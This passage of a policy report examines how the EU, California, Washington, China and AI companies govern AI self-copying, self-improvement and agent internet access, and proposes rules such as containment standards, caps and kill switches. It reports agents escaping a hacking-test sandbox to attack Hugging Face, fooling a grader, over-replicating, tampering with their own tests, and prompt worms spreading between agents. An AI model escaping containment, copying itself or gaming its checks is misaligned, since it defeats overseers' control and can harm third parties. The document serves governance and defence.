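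An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

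If the official's reading is right, the Commission could act after an escape but could not require a better sandbox beforehand. This is a serious weakness for a model that can copy itself, because once it has escaped it may be running on machines that its developer does not control.

The Code helps with part of the problem because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to assess and reduce risks during development as well. The Commission may therefore do better to ask whether signatories kept to the Code than to argue about when a model enters service, though this would not help with companies that never signed.

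### California's definition of an incident

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Those summaries could cover automated AI research, which the law does not otherwise single out.

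Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law, as set out in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), defines such incidents in four ways:

| Definition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known removal of such weights, and no known injury |
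| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | The right kind of event, but nothing public suggests damage on the required scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three, summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), all require actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The July attack was arguably both, but as far as anyone knows it did not cause that much harm.

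The fourth definition requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim goes further than the law's wording, because ExploitGym tested whether models could hack, and OpenAI had not designed it to make them deceive the company.

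OpenAI's better argument for not having to report under this definition is that the agents seem to have been trying to fool the test's grader, not people. A prosecutor could reply that fooling a developer's grader is a way of getting around the developer's controls. The attack may therefore not be exempt from reporting, although KQED and Politico both treated its exemption as settled.

McCandlish blamed the gap on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the threshold would bring in more models, but the first three definitions would still require injury or enormous damage.

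SB 53 is particularly weak on models copying themselves. If a model sent its own weights to a stranger's server and nobody was harmed, the developer would not have to report this to California unless the model had also deceived the developer. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report it to the AI Office. California's definition of a reportable incident does not mention messages between agents either, and it covers what a model does with internet access but not the access itself.

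### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

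That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and would not require anyone to be hurt first, but it is narrow. It would not cover the agents' first escape onto the internet, in May, which did not by itself compromise anyone else's information. It would also not cover a model that copied itself to a rented server, even if its developer did not know where it was.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised another objection in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). He thinks the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold weakens this objection for now, because it exempts start-ups from the law's main duties.

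OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether there was time to pass the changes. New York and Illinois have passed laws with stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers.

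Older laws may fill some of the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Washington's voluntary commitments

The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has sometimes acted as though one existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto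 licensing system.

The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its tests cover copying or self-improvement.

A second set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Until then, the auditors may have little more than the companies' own policies to check them against.

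### China's rules

China's binding rules focus on services that companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an AI system's escape during internal testing.

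China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, addresses loss of control directly. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. But the framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty merely for ignoring it.

### Why companies downgraded copying

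The EU's Code and SB 53 both make companies write their own safety policies, so the effect of these rules depends heavily on which dangers the policies cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five such policies with the Code. Air and colleagues at Palisade point out that the two best-known companies had by then already given self-copying a smaller role.

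Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model showed signs that it could replicate on its own. The October 2024 version replaced this with a "checkpoint" for autonomous work in general. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests, but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that this level of autonomy is a step toward greater dangers, such as automated AI research, for which it set separate thresholds.

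OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, also from 2023, included self-copying under "model autonomy", a risk for which it set thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It said a risk needs a threshold only if it meets five criteria, including that severe harm is plausible and that OpenAI can measure the capability. It judged that the research categories did not yet meet all five, but that AI self-improvement did, so it kept the thresholds for self-improvement.

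OpenAI's definition of this research category also excludes copying that depends on abilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. This makes some sense, because a model that breaks into well-defended servers to copy itself should reach the hacking threshold first. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking, and the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

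But a model does not always need much hacking skill to copy itself. A hacking threshold would miss a model that can spread only to badly defended servers, and an agent that rents a server to run on. The change was easier to justify in early 2025, when no model in a published test had yet broken into a server and installed a working copy of itself.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when a model approaches certain red lines, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment that KQED cites. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules again since the July attack.

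### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

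Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because if a company waited for proof, the speed-up might be well under way before its safeguards were ready. But outsiders will find a decision based on a forecast hard to check, because nobody can yet measure what next year's models will do.

Neither the EU nor California sets a pace of research at which developers must slow down, so the legal consequences depend mainly on Anthropic's own policy. SB 53 requires the company to take the steps its published framework prescribes at this level, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. The EU's Code requires Anthropic to review its framework if a change in how it develops models could make the risks unacceptable. Anthropic may also change the policy, but California would require it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the Code would require it to send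 the AI Office the new text within five business days and explain what had changed and why.

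## What rules could govern copying and self-improvement?

A ban on models that can copy or improve themselves would be simpler than the current laws, but the best-known draft would be very hard to apply. Milder rules are more practical, though most need someone to define the threshold at which they apply.

### Testing the Beijing red line

The scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", but it is hard to say what this would forbid.

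Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. On a busy evening the agent starts ten more copies of itself, using a command the shop gave it for this purpose. If permission given in advance counts as approval, a company could approve unlimited copies forever, and the ban would do very little. If someone has to approve each copy, the shop needs an employee on duty all night. A workable compromise would let people approve copying in advance, but only up to a stated number, on named machines and until a stated date. A cap like this would have limited the Qwen agent that made 66 copies where 20 were enough.

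Suppose an agent at an AI company writes 10,000 lines of training code overnight, and an engineer approves them unread. The company has arguably kept to the red line, because a human explicitly approved the code. The red line's requirement of human "assistance" adds little, because the same approval might count as assistance too. Reading the code at 300 lines an hour would take about 33 hours, and a company that insisted on it would lose much of the benefit of using AI. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear.

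An agent may well improve itself by saving notes for its next session, as the small replicators in Anthropic's experiment did. A definition of self-improvement that covers only changes to weights would exclude ordinary to-do lists, but it would also exclude the replicators' notes and agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine that edit their own software. Any definition narrow enough to exclude to-do lists will probably exclude some real improvement too.

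The words "able to" are the biggest problem, because they make the rule ban the ability itself. The small Qwen model in Palisade's demonstration already crosses this line, and because anyone can download it, no regulator can recall the copies. For new models, the Beijing scientists wanted developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that the models would not cross it. No developer has produced such a proof for a large model, and a model's failure to copy itself in a test does little to prove that it can't. A strict regulator would therefore have to keep most capable new models off the market, while a lenient one would rely on much the same tests that companies already run.

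A regulator could keep the aim of the red line and replace its vaguest words:

| Words in the red line | A version that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| "able to" | The operator must prevent the act |
| "copy" | Start a working copy beyond the number, machines and dates a person has approved |
| "improve itself" | Change its own weights, its permissions or the software that enforces them |
| "similar or greater abilities" | Scores at or above the original's on named tests |
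| "explicit human approval" | Sign-off by a named person who can explain what the change does and how someone tested it |

This turns the ban into a duty on whoever runs the system. It would cost careful companies fairly little, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from deliberately releasing a worm, which is already illegal in most countries.

### Protecting weights and checking cloud customers

A rule on guarding a closed model's weights can have a clear trigger, the day training starts. Clymer and colleagues want security strong enough to stop very well-resourced thieves and the AI systems themselves. They warn that this level of security is far beyond what leading companies have now and would take years to reach.

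Some useful measures are simpler, such as limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a company's model gives customers 10 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes in total. If the company caps outgoing data at 25 gigabytes a day, only 5 are left over, and a weights file of 1,000 gigabytes would take 200 days to leak out. An inspector could test the cap by trying to send out a dummy file. None of this helps with models whose weights are already public.

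Copies of a public model still need hardware, and renting is the easiest way to get it. A government could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents a suitable processor, as banks must when someone opens an account. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, along with reports on the training of large models. But rules designed to find large training runs would miss self-copying, because a processor that rents for $2 an hour costs $48 a day, about as much as a student project might. Identity checks would have to cover small customers, many of whom would find them a nuisance, and an agent could still get around them with a stolen identity or a hijacked machine.

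Checks like these could help even if many copies got past them. In the earlier example, which used invented rates of 0.6 new copies and 0.5 removals a day, preventing a fifth of new copies would lower the copying rate to 0.48. That is below the removal rate, so every outbreak would eventually end.

### Reporting how much research AI does

Governments can't sensibly limit self-improvement if they don't know how much of it is happening. Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, name three things that AI companies do not report systematically: the share of research they have automated, the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, and how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. They look for policies that would perform well whether progress is fast or slow. Mandatory reporting is one such policy, because the figures would be useful in either case. As CSET points out, the new transparency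 laws don't focus on such indicators, so outsiders depend on whatever companies choose to release.

A law could easily require each leading developer to report every three months, but defining what they should report is much harder. Using its own figures, Anthropic could report that AI does none, 26% or more than 90% of the work, depending on how much autonomy the law requires before it counts work as done by AI. Computing power is easier to audit because data centres record who uses their processors, whereas tracing an idea to its source may be impossible when people and agents work on it together.

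Reports cost little to prepare, but they may help competitors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours publishing them, but would give some particularly sensitive information only to the US government. The government would need staff who can understand what it receives. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government.

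### Four safeguards for automated research

Clymer and colleagues drew up their proposals after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. One of the authors is Xudong Pan, of the Fudan copying experiments. They ask companies to do four things:

- understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, even when AI does most of the work;
- detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs nobody authorised;
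- quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research;
- keep people and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. By the paper's definition, a company has reached that point if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. As a rough calculation, if AI multiplies research output by 2.83, as METR estimated for one set of assumptions about Anthropic's engineers, giving it up would cut output by 65%. Laying off half the staff would cut it by about 50% if output is proportional to staff, so Anthropic would be past the threshold. If half of the new code is padding and the true multiplier is 2, Anthropic would be exactly at the threshold.

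The other two safeguards are for a more dangerous stage, when AI could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues propose no way to measure whether AI has reached this stage. They also describe both thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action, so legislators couldn't simply copy them into a law.

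Monitoring computing power is probably the easiest of the four to verify, because an inspector can compare the hours each processor ran with a list of approved jobs. But a rule against serious misuse could miss many copies of a model. In a data centre with 100,000 processors, a 1% discrepancy is 1,000 processors, enough to run 500 copies of a model that needs two. Most of the effort is in preparation. The paper estimated in 2025 that most of these practices would take more than two years to put in place, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will have them ready too late.

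### Limits on the speed of research

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a more precise trigger. It treats AI that could triple a company's pace of software progress as very dangerous, and recommends a pause once the pace has doubled, unless the company has strong protections. The pace has doubled if, plausibly because of AI, the company makes as much software progress in 18 months as it would have made in three years at the 2020–23 pace. The protections include security against governments that might steal the weights, and an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions.

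It is unclear whether Anthropic has met this condition. The doubling METR found is relative to 2024–25 and is based on test scores, which reflect computing power as well as better software. METR and Tadepalli also disagree about how much of the doubling AI caused. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could use any of these points to make a credible case against one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches RSI initiative* notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

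Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period that wouldn't require anyone to measure the pace. It is one of five principles for legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

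Research would go on during the wait, with the older model helping. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. A wait of *W* days then delays the next model by:

W × (1 − 1/s)

This holds as long as the company doesn't finish the next model before the wait ends. The wait also limits how often a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six such steps a year.

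| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research 10 times as fast | Most steps in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 81 days | 4 |

The rule therefore imposes little burden while AI helps research only modestly, and slows progress most when AI speeds up research greatly. This is a big advantage, since nobody knows how large that speedup will be.

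Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei argues that even a wait this short prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations, and calculates that six waits would delay this by 84 days, assuming for the sake of argument that no progress happens during them. The delay would be only 28 days if the older model kept working during each wait and the newer one would have been 1.5 times as fast.

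A longer wait would still need a good definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could release ten updates, each slightly better than the last, and never trigger the rule. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. Anthropic lets its safety and security teams use the new model during the 14 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). That makes sense, but Forethought warns that safety research may be hard to separate from other research. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. Access records would show which teams used the model, and the evaluators now working inside companies could check what they used it for.

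Evaluators also need enough time to learn something. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the shorter wait Amodei proposes. The comparison is rough because the review covered a whole company rather than a single model, but evaluators can hardly do work of that depth in 14 days.

Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which its CEO, Amodei, calls substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A legal requirement to wait would reduce this disadvantage,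 but only relative to the other companies it covers.

### OpenAI's condition

OpenAI's position sounds stricter. The company wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A rule based on this statement would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one person clicking "approve", like the engineer with the unread code, and its research would not be fully autonomous. The statement also includes no test for "safely", so the company would presumably decide for itself when the condition was met.

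OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since suggested a different kind of limit. In an essay of 30 November, they argue for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if its goals were right. Reece, a software developer, observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far it gets.

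A good system would probably need both kinds of limit, because a waiting period alone only postpones dangerous abilities, and a ceiling alone may give evaluators very little time to notice that a model is about to reach it. Amodei's plan includes a ceiling of sorts, since governments could block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That ceiling would run into all the problems of measuring capability. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would need a definition of superintelligence, as OpenAI's limit does.

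### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small, custom models that businesses use, according to an Axios column carried in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

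This is a serious objection to some of the rules. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. But Parekh reports that Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. If legislators kept to that, most small firms would pay nothing. The exemption would also leave out small models, which can already copy themselves. A rule on copying would have to cover them in some other way, such as through checks on rented hardware.

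Sacks had made a different argument in September, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces it. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He thought customers and the threat of lawsuits already gave them good reasons to be careful.

Anthropic's delay suggests he is partly right, since a company can act alone and would be more convincing if it did more. But Anthropic chose to wait 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone, roughly what one would expect of a company that fears falling behind. That fear is a reason for a common rule, even if the company would also profit from one. Regulatory capture is more likely in the details of the rule, for example if the leading companies choose the auditors or write the tests. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports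 independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators already have a way to handle software that keeps changing. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Fully reviewing every version would take too long, but a bad update could kill someone.

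The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes might promise to release a retrained version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. The company can then make the planned changes without asking again. If it wants the program to look for tumours as well, it generally has to go back to the FDA.

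Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", so the system does not need a new assessment.

An approved plan could work well for some of the cases that make the Beijing red line awkward. It could let an agent start up to 20 copies on its owner's machines, keep readable notes, or retrain on new customer questions every week. Anything outside the plan would need new approval, so the trigger is clear, and an inspector could compare the records with the plan. This would also cost much less than reviewing every update.

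It works less well when nobody can foresee the changes. The stroke program has one job, so a fixed set of scans tests most of what matters. A general-purpose model that retrains itself to write better code may also become better at breaking into servers, and no one would have listed that as an intended change. The plan could instead set limits on the results, allowing any change that keeps the model's scores on hacking and copying tests below a certain level, gives it no new access and lets the operator restore the previous version.

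Such limits are only as reliable as the tests used to enforce them, so the system must not be able to tamper with those tests. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents tampered with its own. The plan should also compare every version with the one the regulator originally approved, because small declines add up. If each update may lower a safety score by 2% from the previous version, 50 updates could lower it by 64%.

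Building a successor is the hardest case, because nobody knows in advance everything a new model will be able to do. A plan could still set points at which the company must stop and test. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes similar checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined capability threshold can't advance without evidence that it has specific safety properties. The company would have to agree to its checkpoints before training, when it wouldn't yet know how much money it would lose by keeping to them.

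## What rules could govern internet access and communication between systems?

A rule that kept agents off the internet would remove most of the reasons for having them. A personal assistant couldn't book a flight, for example, without access to an airline's website. A ban on communication between agents would be almost as restrictive, because any two agents that can edit the same file or web page can leave each other notes there. OpenAI's agents did this in a service meant for software packages. Regulators therefore have to set conditions on access, as financial regulators have done for programs that trade shares.

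### The precedent of automated trading

Trading programs react to one another within milliseconds, so a faulty one can do a lot of damage before anybody notices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

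The SEC proposed the main American rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010, before the "flash crash" of 6 May. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how one firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth over $4 billion in an already nervous market, and the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. Slides by the two regulators, the CFTC and SEC (2010), show the S&P 500 share index down 4.35% at 2:40 pm and 8.58% a few minutes later. The SEC adopted the rule that November, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. They must check each order before it reaches an exchange and block any that exceeds a preset limit or looks like a mistake. With few exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, even if a customer's program sends the order.

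Knight Capital, a large broker, broke an existing rule on 1 August 2012 after it installed new code incorrectly and activated a defective function in its order system. In 45 minutes, the system sent more than 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill, and Knight lost over $460 million. Nobody had acted on 97 automated emails that mentioned the error before the market opened. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

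The EU's July 2016 standard is more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, firms must test their programs away from the live market and limit the number and value of orders before they start. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

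How well these rules work depends on how well firms apply them. After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' checks on orders and found them "not always robust", according to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

### What the internet lacks

The recovery from the flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices that evening. Many other trades at very low prices stood. The SEC later approved price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU exchanges to limit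 how many orders each member can send per second.

These measures work because every order goes through an exchange, which knows its members and records their trades. By contrast, nobody can pause the whole internet for five seconds or take back a password that an attacker has copied.

| Rule for trading | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it need a central exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before each order | Caps on messages, spending and new machines | No |
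| Separate test environment | Sandbox | No |
| Cancelling all of a firm's open orders | Stopping all of an operator's agents and cancelling their logins | No, but it can't undo finished actions |
| Identifying who is behind each order | Verifiable agent identifiers | Partly, since an exchange can refuse unidentified orders |
| Pausing the whole market | None | Yes |
| Cancelling bad trades afterwards | Backups and refunds, in some cases | Mostly |

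A few large companies could do part of an exchange's job. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) proposes an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", through which the main model and cloud providers would jointly detect and disrupt agents that attack computer systems. Despite its name, this would be a way to share warnings and coordinate. A worm could bypass it by running public model weights on hijacked machines.

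### Containment during testing

A test environment for a trading program mainly has to protect the market from the program's mistakes. A sandbox for a hacking test is harder to secure, because the system inside may search for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

A containment standard could turn the lessons of that incident into requirements an inspector can check:

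- The company copies approved software into the sandbox before the test, so that no live service connects it to the outside.
- Each agent has its own login and can't write to anything that other agents read, unless the test is about cooperation.
- A separate team tries to break out first, using models at least as capable as the ones in the test.
- Someone on duty has the authority to stop the run, and has to stop it if traffic appears where there should be none.

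The first requirement is inconvenient because a missing package would mean restarting the test. It should therefore apply most strictly when a developer has switched off a model's safeguards or is testing a model more capable than any it has released.

Such a standard would have to apply before release, a period that existing laws cover poorly. Covino and colleagues want the US government to clarify that its voluntary testing framework applies from the day a company starts using a model internally. They would also ask companies which internal systems an agent could use to influence the training or testing of a future model if it took them over. Those systems need the strongest barriers, because an agent that gets into them could affect every later version.

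Most internal agents cannot be completely isolated. An agent that works on a company's code must be able to change that code, so its safety depends more on the permissions of each of its accounts than on isolation.

### Limits on each account and tool

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that one planted instruction can make a workplace agent email thousands of people, delete data or misuse a login. A cap on such actions makes the attack much less harmful. Suppose 10% of the agents that receive a prompt worm obey it and email it to others. If each infected agent can email 20 others, it infects two on average, and the worm spreads. If the email software stops after nine new recipients until a person approves more, each infected agent infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak eventually dies out. RTS 6 includes a similar limit for automated trading: after a strategy has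 run a set number of times, the system switches it off until a designated employee switches it back on.

Limits also have to cover totals, because an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without asking can still spend $4,950 on 50 purchases of $99. Requiring approval for every purchase would not reliably prevent this, since people soon stop reading the requests. OpenAI has also observed that a model working for a long time can learn what an approval system fails to check, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*.

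An agent must not enforce its own limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined academic designs for trading agents built on language models and found that the agents consider risk but rarely enforce limits on it. The inputs to a safety check may also contain planted instructions. A second language model that judges whether an order looks reasonable might follow them, but a simple program that compares the order with a numerical limit would not.

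The same paper recommends that an agent which breaches a limit should halt without selling what it holds. If many agents owned the same stock and all sold at once, the safeguard could cause a crash. Halting is a good default for other agents too. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through reorganising a company's files should stop and wait for a person, because trying to put everything back could do more damage.

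### Knowing whose agent it is

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to identify the program and the trader or client behind each order, so that it can withdraw the right ones. Covino and colleagues propose persistent, verifiable identifiers for AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The company running an agent could attach a cryptographic signature to each request. A website would check the signature against a public list to identify the responsible company and the agent's individual number.

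The website wouldn't need the user's name. RTS 6 already has a rule for brokers whose clients pass their market access on to their own customers. The broker must be able to tell these customers' orders apart but doesn't have to know who they are. A persistent number would still let websites recognise the same agent on every visit and build a profile of its owner. A number that changes from site to site would prevent most of this, and the company could keep the list that connects the numbers.

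Signatures would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were using other people's logins and had no reason to identify themselves. OpenAI's network could have signed all outgoing traffic automatically, and Hugging Face might then have known days earlier whom to call. But an agent that sends its traffic through another website, as some of OpenAI's did in May, would lose the signature.

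Identifiers are therefore most useful when an honest company's agent misbehaves. They do little against criminals, because a website can't refuse all unsigned requests without also turning away people using ordinary browsers. A signature also identifies only the sender of a message, so the agent receiving it still has to check whether that sender is entitled to give it orders.

### Keeping the messages

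Storage is no obstacle to keeping records, since the 70,000 or so messages and files from the July attack would take up only 0.7 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. Making the records complete is harder, because they have to include anything an agent writes where another agent can read it. The agents must also be unable to edit the records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends monitoring that is independent of the agent and covers its tool use, with records good enough for a later investigation.

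When agents from two companies communicate, each company can keep its own record. RTS 6 requires trading firms to compare their records with those of exchanges and brokers, and AI companies could do the same. If one company has 500 messages between two agents and the other has 430, someone should investigate the difference.

Privacy is the strongest objection. A personal assistant's messages may mention its owner's illnesses or debts, and a law requiring companies to keep them all would create a tempting target for thieves. A compromise would be to keep the times, senders and recipients for a year but the contents for only a month, unless there is an incident. This would sometimes destroy evidence. For example, the contents of the first notes by OpenAI's agents would have been deleted by the time the company recognised the problem.

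### The AI Kill Switch Act

Most proposals for stopping AI systems quickly put the duty on the developer. The best-known American one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would work as follows:

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices |
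| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
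| When? | Once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order. The maximum daily penalty equals about nine hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and about 15 days' revenue for one that only just qualifies.

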